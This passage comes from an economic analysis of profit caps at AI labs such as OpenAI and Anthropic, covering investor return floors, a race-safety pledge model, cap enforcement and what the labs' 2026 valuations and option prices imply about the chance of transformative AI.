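The cap passes the appetite for extreme outcomes to the residual claimant rather than removing it. Under the 100x cap in the two-plan example, the residual claimant expects nothing from plan A and 10x from plan B. It would prefer B even if B's chance of success were 1% instead of 5%, though B would then be worth only 3x in total, less than a third as much as A.

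At OpenAI, the nonprofit controlled the company and also held the residual claim. If it had cared only about its future income, it would have wanted more risk than anyone else in the company. This incentive was probably weaker in practice, because the nonprofit's legal duty was to its mission and its directors could not keep the money. But a charity that expects to do great good with a trillion dollars may still want to take risks to get it. Giving the nonprofit a small ordinary stake alongside the residual claim would reduce the problem, because it would then also lose something if the company failed.

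Investors and the residual claimant also disagree about when payouts should happen. Investors near a fixed cap want to be paid soon, but the residual claimant can wait because all further growth belongs to it. If the cap rises by 20% a year, investors can wait and the residual claimant wants payouts to happen soon.

Employees are harder to predict. Like Broughman and Wansley's founders, many have most of their wealth in one company, which should make them cautious and eager to sell some shares. But stock options are worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, and staff can lose a job without losing their savings. A cap on employees' gains makes extreme outcomes less attractive to them, but they still have the same interest in protecting a stake that is already valuable.

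Founders' and employees' preferences can matter more than those of outside shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A cap meant to change the company's decisions would therefore have to cover their stakes, because outside investors have few votes and, at present, little leverage.

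## How low can a cap go before investors stay away?

An investor who sees a 10% chance of success, expects to wait ten years and wants an average return of 25% a year needs a cap of at least 93x. If the chance of success is 50% and the wait is five years, about 6x is enough. These minimums are higher when investors can choose uncapped rivals instead. OpenAI raised more than $10 billion with caps, but by late 2024 it needed far more money, and new investors made their funding conditional on removing the caps.

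### The lowest acceptable cap

Suppose an investment can end in only two ways. With probability p it reaches the cap after T years and pays m times the stake, and otherwise it pays nothing. The average payoff is p × m. If the investor could earn an average of r a year elsewhere at similar risk, each dollar would grow to (1 + r)^T over the same period. The investor accepts the deal only if

p × m ≥ (1 + r)^T

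which gives

lowest acceptable cap = (1 + r)^T ÷ p

If an investment has a 10% chance of reaching its cap after 10 years and otherwise pays nothing, the cap must be at least 93x to match the average return from investing elsewhere at 25% a year, which turns $1 into $9.31. With the same odds, a 100x cap pays 10x on average, or about 26% a year.

| Chance of reaching the cap | 25% a year, ten years | 25% a year, five years | 10% a year, ten years |
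|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 931x | 305x | 259x |
| 10% | 93x | 31x | 26x |
| 25% | 37x | 12x | 10x |
| 50% | 19x | 6x | 5x |
| 90% | 10x | 3.4x | 2.9x |

The required return r is an average that already allows for failures. Venture investors often quote the return they hope for from a deal that works, and putting that number into the formula would count the risk of failure twice. The last column uses roughly the long-run return on US stocks, which is probably too low for a risky startup.

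The lowest cap investors will accept falls as success becomes more likely, which is a good reason for giving later investors lower caps. Under its 7.1x cap, Microsoft could have earned at most 22% a year over ten years, even if success had been certain. An investor who wanted 25% a year would have refused those terms. Microsoft had other reasons to invest, including its share of OpenAI's revenue.

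Companies can usually win over reluctant investors by selling shares at a lower price, but that doesn't help when a success would already return more than the cap. If a success would return 300x without a cap, halving the entry price raises that to 600x, but an investor capped at 100x still receives 100x.

Most real investments can also end somewhere between a total loss and the cap, and then a lower price helps. Suppose the average early investment returns 2.5x over ten years and large wins are as common as in Correlation's data. A 100x cap cuts the average to about 2x, which lowers the annual return from 9.6% to about 7%. A 22% lower share price would make up the difference. A 10x cap at the original price would cut the average to about 1.4x, or 3% a year.

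Venture funds have a further constraint because they count on one or two winners to pay for everything else. Weiss argues that they may decline to invest in a capped company because it is less likely to "return the fund". In the earlier example of a fund with 20 equal investments, a single winner capped at 20x only just returned the fund. With a lower cap, no single investment could do so, however likely it was to succeed.

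A cap that rises over time can start much lower. If it grows by g a year from the date of the investment,

lowest acceptable starting cap = ((1 + r) ÷ (1 + g))^T ÷ p

If the cap rises 20% a year, the 93x floor falls to 15x. OpenAI's increases began only in 2025, so its first investors would have benefited less from them.

### Why uncapped rivals raise the floor

Suppose two AI labs each have a 10% chance of making their investors 300x in ten years. An uncapped stake returns 30x on average, or about 40% a year, while a stake with a 100x cap returns 10x, or 26% a year. The capped lab would need a 30% chance of success to be equally attractive.

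Investors wouldn't all abandon the capped lab, because they would bid up the price of its rival's shares. When those shares cost three times as much, both investments return 26% a year. The rival can then raise three times as much money by selling the same percentage of itself, and buy three times as much computing power.

The required return in the formula therefore depends on what competitors offer. At a 10% chance and a ten-year wait, an investor who can get 30% a year from a competitor needs a cap of 138x, and one who can get 35% needs 201x.

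### What OpenAI's investors asked for

According to OpenAI (2024), the company thought in 2019 that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. It first raised just over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024), it raised more than $10 billion in total under the caps, most of it from Microsoft.

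Anthropic, which did not cap its investors' returns, raised much less than OpenAI in its early years. The three rounds that Weiss lists, up to mid-2023, total about $1.15 billion. Caps did not stop OpenAI from raising more than its main startup rival, although Microsoft was an unusual investor with commercial reasons to fund it.

In 2024, Reuters reported that the $150 billion valuation under discussion depended on removing the cap, and that OpenAI would otherwise have to renegotiate it, probably downwards. OpenAI closed the round at $157 billion, and Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if the restructuring took more than two years. OpenAI still had some bargaining power. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that the company wanted these investors to stay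 out of rival companies.

That December, OpenAI wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of investment it now required. OpenAI was arguing for a change it wanted, so this is weaker evidence than the contracts.

The clearest contractual evidence comes from SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out an investment of up to $40 billion at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. SoftBank and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would shrink to $10 billion unless OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall", the order in which it paid out money, so half of the $40 billion depended on the change. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025, two months after OpenAI restructured, according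 to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

SoftBank's condition covered existing investors' claims as well as any cap on its own return. Holders of OpenAI's 2023 claims could receive up to $275 billion, more than SoftBank thought the whole company was worth, and Microsoft's part was due to grow by 20% a year. A new investor had reason to want those claims removed even if its own return was unlikely to reach a cap. The deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion, including the new money. The November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion is about four times that, before dilution, so a 7x cap on SoftBank's investment would not have taken effect yet.

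Part of the objection was to the unfamiliar structure. Sam Altman told reporters that the new structure would be "more understandable" and would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies (Fortune, 2025). Investors prefer familiar paperwork. Weiss cites estimates that fewer than 6% of US startups are limited liability companies, as OpenAI's subsidiary was, and that 85% of startup charters filed in 2022 followed one standard model.

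OpenAI's valuation rose quickly after it removed its profit caps. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes another $30 billion investment, agreed in February 2026, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. But OpenAI's sales were also growing fast, so the rise can't be credited to the restructuring alone.

Anthropic's investors accepted less control, with no cap on their gains. In 2023 the company gave an outside trust the power to elect a growing share of its board. Its first three rounds were between 11 and 25 times the size of the typical startup round at the same stage. Advocates of reducing extreme AI risks led the first two, and such investors might well have accepted a cap too.

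Weiss attributes both companies' early success to their bargaining power, since investors will overlook strange terms to back a famous team. That power shrinks as a company needs more money. A lab that needs $10 billion can look for the investors who mind a cap least. By May 2025, Altman was writing about hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions (OpenAI, 2025). A lab raising that much also needs the investors most averse to a cap, so it can't set the cap lower than they will accept.

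### Can sharing the prize slow a race?

A cap could slow AI development by reducing the money available for it. It could also make developers less desperate to win, because a firm that comes second loses less if the winner has to share its profits. Bova and colleagues study the second effect by looking at a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits. A profit cap works in much the same way when the winner's success is very large.

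The earlier formula for the winner's safety, its lead divided by enmity, follows from how firms compete in this model. A firm's score is its capability (its speed without precautions) minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by being less safe. Suppose the leader is ahead by D in capability and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by choosing safety just below s − D, which gives it an average payoff of about s − D. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s, which is at least as good as long as s is no higher than D ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses s = D ÷ e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e.

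Now every firm pledges a share t of the prize to good causes. Let d be how bad firms consider such a donation, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge lowers the value of winning, but it lowers the gap between winning and losing by more, and enmity in the formula becomes

effective enmity = e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d)

With the numbers from the earlier example (a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and a d of 0.2), both firms gain from the pledge.

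| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Leader's average payoff | Runner-up's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| half | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The leader does better by giving away 79% of the prize because its chance of surviving to collect anything rises from 25% to 100%. The race also slows because the winner gives up speed for safety.

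In the main version, firms decide whether to join the pledge before they know who is ahead, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Each firm compares its average payoff with and without the pledge. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster without a pledge is 23%. Both firms would pledge the entire prize, which guarantees full safety, as long as they considered the donations no more than about 42% as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the chance of disaster without a pledge is 45%, and the 42% limit rises to 67%.

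Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but in their two-firm example the leader can often want to. In 56% of races, the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully safe without a pledge, so it gains nothing by giving money away. If the firms have pledged everything and consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the leader would rather be released from the pledge in 72% of races. The conclusion holds up better in crowded races, where large leads are less common. With five firms, the leader is fully safe without a pledge in only 24% of races. But in the model, a firm is most likely to want out of the pledge when it has pulled far ahead, and that firm is also the most likely to make extraordinary profits.

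Several of the model's assumptions favour the pledge. It assumes that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, and that no firm can make a windfall without risking a disaster. It also assumes that capabilities are fixed, so promising to give away the prize never makes it harder to raise money. This last assumption is the doubtful one for a profit cap.

### One capped firm or all of them

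In an extension of the model, a cap can improve safety even if only one lab adopts it, despite the objection that such a lab would merely lose ground to labs without caps. If only the leader in the table's example pledged half its prize, its uncapped rival would mind losing less, so the winner's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, nearly as much as if both had pledged. If the runner-up alone pledged, safety would rise only to 0.26.

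But the pledge may also reduce the leader's funding and therefore slow it down. If its lead shrank from 0.2 to 0.125, safety would be back at 0.25. If the lead shrank further, the race would be more dangerous than without the pledge, and eventually the uncapped rival would win. A cap on a single firm therefore helps only if that firm is ahead and loses no more than about three eighths of its lead because of the cap. Nobody has measured how much a cap slows a firm down.

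The result also depends on what rivals think of whoever receives the profits above the cap. They may not mind losing to a lab whose profits go to causes they support. If the money goes to a nonprofit that the lab's own executives help run, they may see little difference from losing to any other competitor.

The natural reply to this objection is to cap every developer. Investors could then no longer switch to an uncapped lab, so they would give up only what they could earn outside AI. With a 10% chance and a ten-year wait, the formula's floor would fall from 138x, when a rival offers 30% a year, to 26x, when the alternative is an ordinary stock portfolio. Universal caps could therefore be several times tighter than a cap that one lab adopts on its own.

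Capping everyone would need either a law or an agreement like the one in the model. Weiss opposes requiring structures like OpenAI's of AI startups in general, because a typical startup lacks the bargaining power to make up for them and society would lose useful technology. That argument is strong against capping every startup but weaker against capping only companies that have already raised, say, $10 billion. Developers that are abroad or run by governments are a harder problem. Bova and colleagues leave to future research how a pledge would work across borders and with competitors that aren't firms.

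### Who can enforce a cap?

Investors will accept a lower cap if they doubt that it will last. Suppose there is a probability q that the company lifts the cap before paying out, in which case success pays its full uncapped value U. Then

lowest acceptable cap = ((1 + r)^T ÷ p − q × U) ÷ (1 − q)

With the original numbers and an uncapped success worth 300x, the lowest cap investors will accept is 93x if they are sure it will hold. If they think there is a 20% chance that the cap will be removed, they will accept one as low as 41x. At about 31%, they would accept almost any cap. A company that raises money easily under a very tight cap may therefore just have investors who doubt the cap will hold.

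Investors who expect a cap to be removed before it binds would often be right. A cap costs them nothing until it is close to binding, and by then they have a great deal to gain from removing it, while the public that would receive the excess has no say in the decision. OpenAI removed its caps in October 2025, probably only a few months before its first investors would have reached theirs.

Several parties could in principle have stopped it:

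- **The nonprofit** was the residual claimant, and its board had to approve the change. That board included Altman, the chief executive. Most members had no shares in the company, but they had to weigh a distant claim against money the company said it needed immediately.
- **The attorneys general** of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but the caps still went. Weiss cites research that describes this kind of supervision as often weak, with limited resources and infrequent action.
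- **Donors** can try the courts. Elon Musk sought up to $134 billion for the nonprofit and an order undoing the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, and lost.
- **Shareholders** of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its stated mission if they own enough stock. Weiss notes that nobody has ever reported such a case in Delaware, and shareholders are the people who gain when a cap disappears.

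Musk's testimony also showed that agreeing to cap profits settles little without agreeing on the cap's level. A promise to cap profits is hard to enforce without a specified level. When OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk that he had earlier accepted capped profits as compatible with a nonprofit, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

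The legal form mattered as well. OpenAI's duty to put its mission above everything else came from the operating agreement of its subsidiary, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring. An operating agreement is a contract, which its parties can usually change.

Weiss's analysis suggests a stronger design, in which a lab gives an independent charity a veto over any change to the cap. Delaware law lets a company grant a chosen shareholder or outside body a veto over particular decisions, either in its charter or by contract. To be independent in practice, the charity would need its own income and no executives in common with the lab. It would also need to be willing to let a funding round fail. Anthropic's trust had a weaker safeguard from the start, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

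## What do the prices of AI labs imply about their future?

To justify their current prices, Anthropic and OpenAI would need to become two of the most profitable companies in history, but AI wouldn't need to transform the world economy. A price of $1.5 trillion is consistent with a 1% chance of transformative AI, a 10% chance or no chance, depending on what the company would be worth with and without it.

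### Prices and revenue in December 2026

Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share was above its initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The shares began trading on November 19. A $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO price implies about 18 billion shares, and the valuations below use that count.

The price has swung widely since. On November 24 the shares fell to about $76, valuing the company at $1.37 trillion (Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). On December 3 they traded at $122.14, a valuation of close to $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). The next day they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market opening (TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

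OpenAI's price changes only when it raises money. *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September but lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money, after some investors resisted. By November 12 OpenAI had raised $15 billion of a planned $30 billion at that price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

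The revenue figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $2.1 trillion (December 4) | $1.25 trillion (November) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Valuation ÷ four times that revenue | 30 | 31 |

Investors are paying almost the same multiple of sales for both companies, even though their recent growth differs. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20% below its own projections. Part of Anthropic's lead may come from accounting, because the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees, according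 to Peterson.

Neither company's price is based on past profits. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In the latest quarter, OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, though accounting differences limit that comparison too.

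### The revenue that would justify the price

A reverse valuation starts from a price and works out the future revenue and profit that would justify it. Peterson applied the method to OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. In simplified form, the equation is

price = discounted cash from years 1 to 10 + discounted cash from all later years

The cash in any year is revenue multiplied by the cash margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, taxes and investment. Discounting divides cash received after t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual return that investors require. For the years after the tenth, cash grows at a steady rate g forever, which gives

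later cash = cash in year ten × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g) ÷ (1 + r)^10

Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate from its level in spring 2026, and that the cash margin rises linearly from −10% to a mature level in year ten. Revenue in year ten is then the only unknown, so it can be calculated from the price.

With a required return of 15%, a mature margin of 25% and later growth of 2%, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, which would produce $330 billion of cash. If that cash then grew by 2% a year, the cash arriving after year ten would be worth about $2.6 trillion at that point. Discounting at 15% for ten years divides that by 4.05, leaving $640 billion, or three quarters of the $852 billion price. The share for Anthropic is almost the same, so a buyer at these prices is mostly paying for cash that arrives after 2036.

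| Required return | Mature cash margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

The required return matters more than the margin. A return of 15% is high for a share that anyone can now buy, since US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the long run. A 40% margin is also optimistic. Peterson calculates roughly equivalent margins of 34.5% for ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions, and 15.6% for the consulting firm Accenture. So the 10% return with the 25% margin seems the most reasonable of the four combinations.

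The required revenue also depends on other assumptions. If the cash after year ten were worth half as much, the two companies would need about 63% more revenue under the strictest assumptions. Early losses matter less. Peterson's main calculation has OpenAI roughly breaking even over its first five years, but the Financial Times reported that the company expected to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. Including those losses raises OpenAI's required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. Doubling the starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2–3%, so the companies' rapid growth since the spring has made the target easier to reach but has barely lowered it.

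Prices have risen a good deal since those valuations. Peterson also tested prices of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. Interpolating between his results gives rough requirements at other prices.

| Valuations | Both companies' revenue in year ten, 15% return and 25% margin | 10% return and 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI $852 billion, Anthropic $965 billion | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |
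| OpenAI $1.25 trillion, Anthropic $1.5 trillion | about $4.3 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| OpenAI $1.43 trillion, Anthropic $2 trillion | $5.37 trillion | $1.41 trillion |
| OpenAI $1.25 trillion, Anthropic $2.2 trillion | about $5.4 trillion | about $1.4 trillion |

At the prices in the last row, a 10% return and a 25% margin would require the two companies to have combined sales of about $2.3 trillion in 2036, a little over 1% of world output. Their sales would have to grow about twentyfold in ten years, or 35% a year, while large companies' sales have typically grown by about 6% a year. Growth of 35% a year would be extraordinary for two companies, but it would not by itself change the growth of the world economy.

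Subscriptions alone could not bring in the required revenue. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. In February 2026, OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users. Even under the most favorable assumptions at the March price, the remaining $295 billion would have to come from customers who pay by usage or from new kinds of income.

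OpenAI has started to sell advertising, has proposed licensing its technology for a share of the results, and owns part of Thrive Holdings, which runs accounting and IT businesses. These may help, but even a consulting business the size of Accenture, which generates about $11 billion of cash a year, would provide only 3% of what each lab needs under the strictest assumptions.

### Why a price doesn't reveal the chance of transformation

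Peterson calculates a single path that would justify the price, but a price is closer to an average over many possible futures. OpenAI's March price would make sense if the company were certain to have $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, or equally if it had a 10% chance of about $14 trillion and a 90% chance of being worthless.

The simplest version has two futures. If p is the chance of transformative AI, then

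price = p × value if AI is transformative + (1 − p) × value if not

and therefore

p = (price − ordinary value) ÷ (transformed value − ordinary value)

Both values are what the shares would be worth today if investors knew which future was coming. The table shows p at three of Anthropic's recent valuations.

| Ordinary value | Transformed value | p at $1.37 trillion | p at $1.5 trillion | p at $2.2 trillion |
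|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 4.2% | 5.6% | 13% |
| $1 trillion | $50 trillion | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| $0.5 trillion | $10 trillion | 9.2% | 10.5% | 18% |
| $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion | none fits | 0% | 8.3% |

Nobody can observe either value, and reasonable guesses vary far more than those in the table. Peterson's range is an example for ordinary value, since the revenue required of the same company at the same price varies almost fourfold with the discount rate and the margin.

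Transformed value is even harder to estimate. If it is $10 trillion today and investors require a 15% annual return, the company would be worth about $40 trillion in ten years. At the earlier ratio of 32 times profits, it would earn about $1.3 trillion a year, or 0.6% of world output in 2036, which is modest for a company at the centre of an economic transformation. A value of $50 trillion today would imply profits of about 3% of world output.

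Changes in the price are as ambiguous as its level. Between November 24 and December 3, Anthropic's valuation rose from $1.37 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, the implied chance of transformative AI more than tripled. But the price would have risen just as much if the chance had stayed at 4.2% and buyers had raised their estimate of the ordinary value from $1 trillion to about $1.9 trillion.

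The formula does set an upper limit on p. Because shares can't be worth less than zero, p can't exceed the price divided by the transformed value. At a price of $1.5 trillion, anyone who thinks Anthropic would be worth $50 trillion in a transformed economy has to conclude either that buyers put the chance of that transformation at 3% or less, or that the price is too low. The limit holds only if buyers value money equally in both futures and shareholders would receive the full $50 trillion.

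### Preferred shares and supplier-investors

A headline valuation can be too high because it applies the price of the newest shares to all shares, even though the newest often carry better terms.

Suppose a company has an equal chance of being worth $1.9 trillion or $0.1 trillion, so it is worth $1 trillion on average. An investor buys 10% in preferred shares, whose holders get their money back first. The stake is worth $190 billion in the good outcome and $100 billion in the bad one, where the investor takes the company's entire value. The stake is therefore worth $145 billion on average, and if the investor pays that much, the headline valuation is $1.45 trillion.

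In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) valued each class of shares separately at 135 US companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. The headline valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, and by their estimates almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

Anthropic's current price doesn't have this problem, because its ordinary shares trade publicly. OpenAI's price might have it. The company described its stock as ordinary after its 2025 restructuring, but SoftBank bought preferred shares with its $30 billion investment in February 2026, according to Peterson. The full terms are not public, so outsiders can't calculate the correction. If OpenAI's $1.25 trillion price were 20% too high, the company would be worth $1.04 trillion. With an ordinary value of $1 trillion and a transformed value of $10 trillion,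 p would then fall from 2.8% to 0.5%.

Some investors also have reasons to pay more than the shares are worth. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC, which make chips or provide computing power. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's stock, and the lab then spends an extra $6 billion on its chips, earning the chipmaker $3 billion in profit. The chipmaker breaks even if the stock is worth only $7 billion.

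In this case the suppliers paid the same $83 as the public, who bought $93.5 billion of stock, so supplier demand probably did little to raise the price. Supplier demand is a bigger concern in private rounds, where a few investors, some of them suppliers, negotiate the price.

Anthropic's market price has a different weakness, which is that few of its shares are available to trade. The IPO and the sale to suppliers together covered about 8% of the company. EconoTimes reports that the shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week around the time they joined an index of very large companies, and they are due to join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21. Funds that track an index have to buy its members at any price, so some of the recent rise may not reflect expected profits.

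### Shares as insurance against AI

Investors might also pay extra for AI shares because they fear AI. Someone who expects AI to take their job can buy shares that would rise in value if that happened. The price would then overstate the chance of transformation.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but an AI system that uses Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline. In the model, each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends grow 3.2-fold and other companies' only 1.2-fold, which raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15% to 32%.

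Households would like to insure themselves by owning a share of whatever makes AI owners rich. They can't buy much of it, because founders and early investors hold it privately or the companies don't exist yet. Listed AI shares are the closest substitute, so households bid up their price.

The model measures this with the price-dividend ratio, a share's price divided by its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ÷ other |
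|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Part of this gap arises because AI dividends might triple, which would make AI shares worth more than others even without the insurance motive. If households valued a dollar the same with or without a singularity, the ratio at a 1% yearly chance would be about 1.2 instead of 2.0, so most of the gap comes from the insurance motive. The risk of extinction narrows the gap because nobody would collect dividends afterwards.

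The same reasoning lowers the estimate of p. In the model, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household whose consumption has fallen by a quarter. Buyers therefore pay for the transformed future as if it were about three times as likely as they believe. At a price of $1.5 trillion, with values of $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the 5.6% in the table becomes 1.8%.

The correction goes the other way if AI makes the typical investor richer. If household consumption rose by 50% instead, an extra dollar would be worth only a fifth as much, and the same price would imply a 23% chance. The two estimates use the same share price and the same pair of company values, and differ only in whether buyers expect to be poorer or richer if AI is transformative.

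Chen's evidence that the premium exists is thin. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but rising profits explain part of that, and the S&P 500 contains many AI companies too. Chen acknowledges that one of the paper's propositions, on when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the price table doesn't depend on it. The model is best read as showing that the insurance motive could be large, without measuring its size.

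### Outcomes in which shareholders are not paid

The calculations so far assume that transformative AI makes the lab's shareholders rich, but it may not. An AI catastrophe could kill them, a government could tax or take over the company, and competition could pass nearly all the gains to customers. The lab might also sell so many new shares before then that today's shareholders own only a tiny fraction of the company.

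Suppose Anthropic is worth $1 trillion without transformative AI. With it, suppose the company is worth $10 trillion if shareholders are paid and nothing if they aren't. The chance of transformative AI implied by a $1.5 trillion price then depends on how likely shareholders are to be paid.

| Share of transformative outcomes in which shareholders are paid | Average transformed value | Chance of transformative AI at $1.5 trillion |
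|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 trillion | 5.6% |
| 50% | $5 trillion | 12.5% |
| 20% | $2 trillion | 50% |
| 15% | $1.5 trillion | 100% |

If shareholders are paid in only 10% of transformative outcomes, the company's average value after transformation equals its ordinary value of $1 trillion, so the chance of transformation doesn't affect its price. Below 10%, a higher chance of transformative AI lowers the price. A moderate share price is therefore evidence against transformative AI only if one also believes that the labs' owners would profit from it.

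There are already small signs that an AI lab's revenue may not keep pace with the usefulness of its models. On one cloud platform, OpenAI's models processed nearly twice as much text in July 2026 as in June, but the value of that usage at published prices grew by only about 15%, according to figures that Peterson cites. GPT-5 also proposed experiments that helped cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo, the OpenAI partner that ran the experiments, now sells a product based on them, and nothing public shows that OpenAI receives a share of the proceeds.

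These cases don't show that the labs will fail to profit. Anthropic's revenue rose by about half in a single quarter, so its customers are willing to pay. But economists have long argued that the profits from an invention often go to whoever owns the factories, customer relationships or other assets needed to sell it, and AI labs frequently don't own those assets. Interest rates don't depend on which company collects the profits, so they offer a separate way to check whether investors expect rapid growth.

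### What option prices add

A share price is one number, so it isn't enough to determine both the chance of an extreme outcome and its size. Option prices provide more data. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to a set date. It pays nothing if the share stays below the strike price and one dollar for each dollar the share is above it.

The price difference between two call options with nearby strike prices gives a rough probability that the share will end above them. If options to buy at $175 and $180 cost $5.00 and $4.50, someone who buys the first and sells the second pays 50 cents. They receive $5 if the share ends above $180 and nothing if it ends below $175. Fifty cents is a fair price for a possible $5 if the chance of receiving it is about 10%, ignoring interest and the narrow range between the two strike prices.

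Option prices could distinguish between scenarios that produce the same share price. All three pairs of values in the next table are consistent with a share price of $83. The strike prices of $277 and $1,107 correspond to company values of $5 trillion and $20 trillion, and each option expires after everyone knows whether AI has been transformative.

| Ordinary and transformed value | p | Share price | Option at $277 | Option at $1,107 |
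|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion and $10 trillion | 5.6% | $83 | $15 | nothing |
| $1 trillion and $50 trillion | 1.0% | $83 | $25 | $17 |
| $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion | 10.5% | $83 | $29 | nothing |

Nobody can yet do this in practice. Exchanges introduced options on Anthropic on November 23 (Bulusu 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). Almost 500,000 contracts had traded by noon the next day, according to Inquisitr, and traders were divided on whether the shares would fall further or recover. These were mostly bets on the near future. The headline of a German report on the launch, *Anthropic mit Optionsmarkt-Debüt* (2026), mentions a fantasy of $180 a share, which would value Anthropic at about $3.3 trillion, a third of the $10 trillion in the table.

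Expiry dates are the larger obstacle. US exchanges seldom list options on single shares more than about three years ahead, but three quarters of the value in Peterson's calculation arrives more than ten years out. Short-dated options can still be informative, because a share price would jump as soon as buyers became convinced that transformation was coming. But they measure only the chance that buyers become convinced before the options expire.

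Ordinary volatility can also produce large gains without any transformation. The standard lognormal model gives these chances that a share rises at least fivefold in two years, if its average price doesn't change:

- 0.4% if its volatility is 50% a year
- 1.7% at 70%
- 3.3% at 100%

MSCI's figures for large stocks imply a volatility of about 26%, but Anthropic's shares rose by more than 60% in ten days. If option prices implied a 2% chance of a fivefold gain, that would therefore be weak evidence that buyers had transformative AI in mind.

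Option prices have the same bias as share prices, because a buyer who wants insurance will overpay for an option that pays out in the future they fear. Trading is also thin at very high strike prices. If the share price has a 1% chance of passing about $550, options near that level with strike prices $10 apart differ in price by only ten cents, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' quotes could easily hide that difference.

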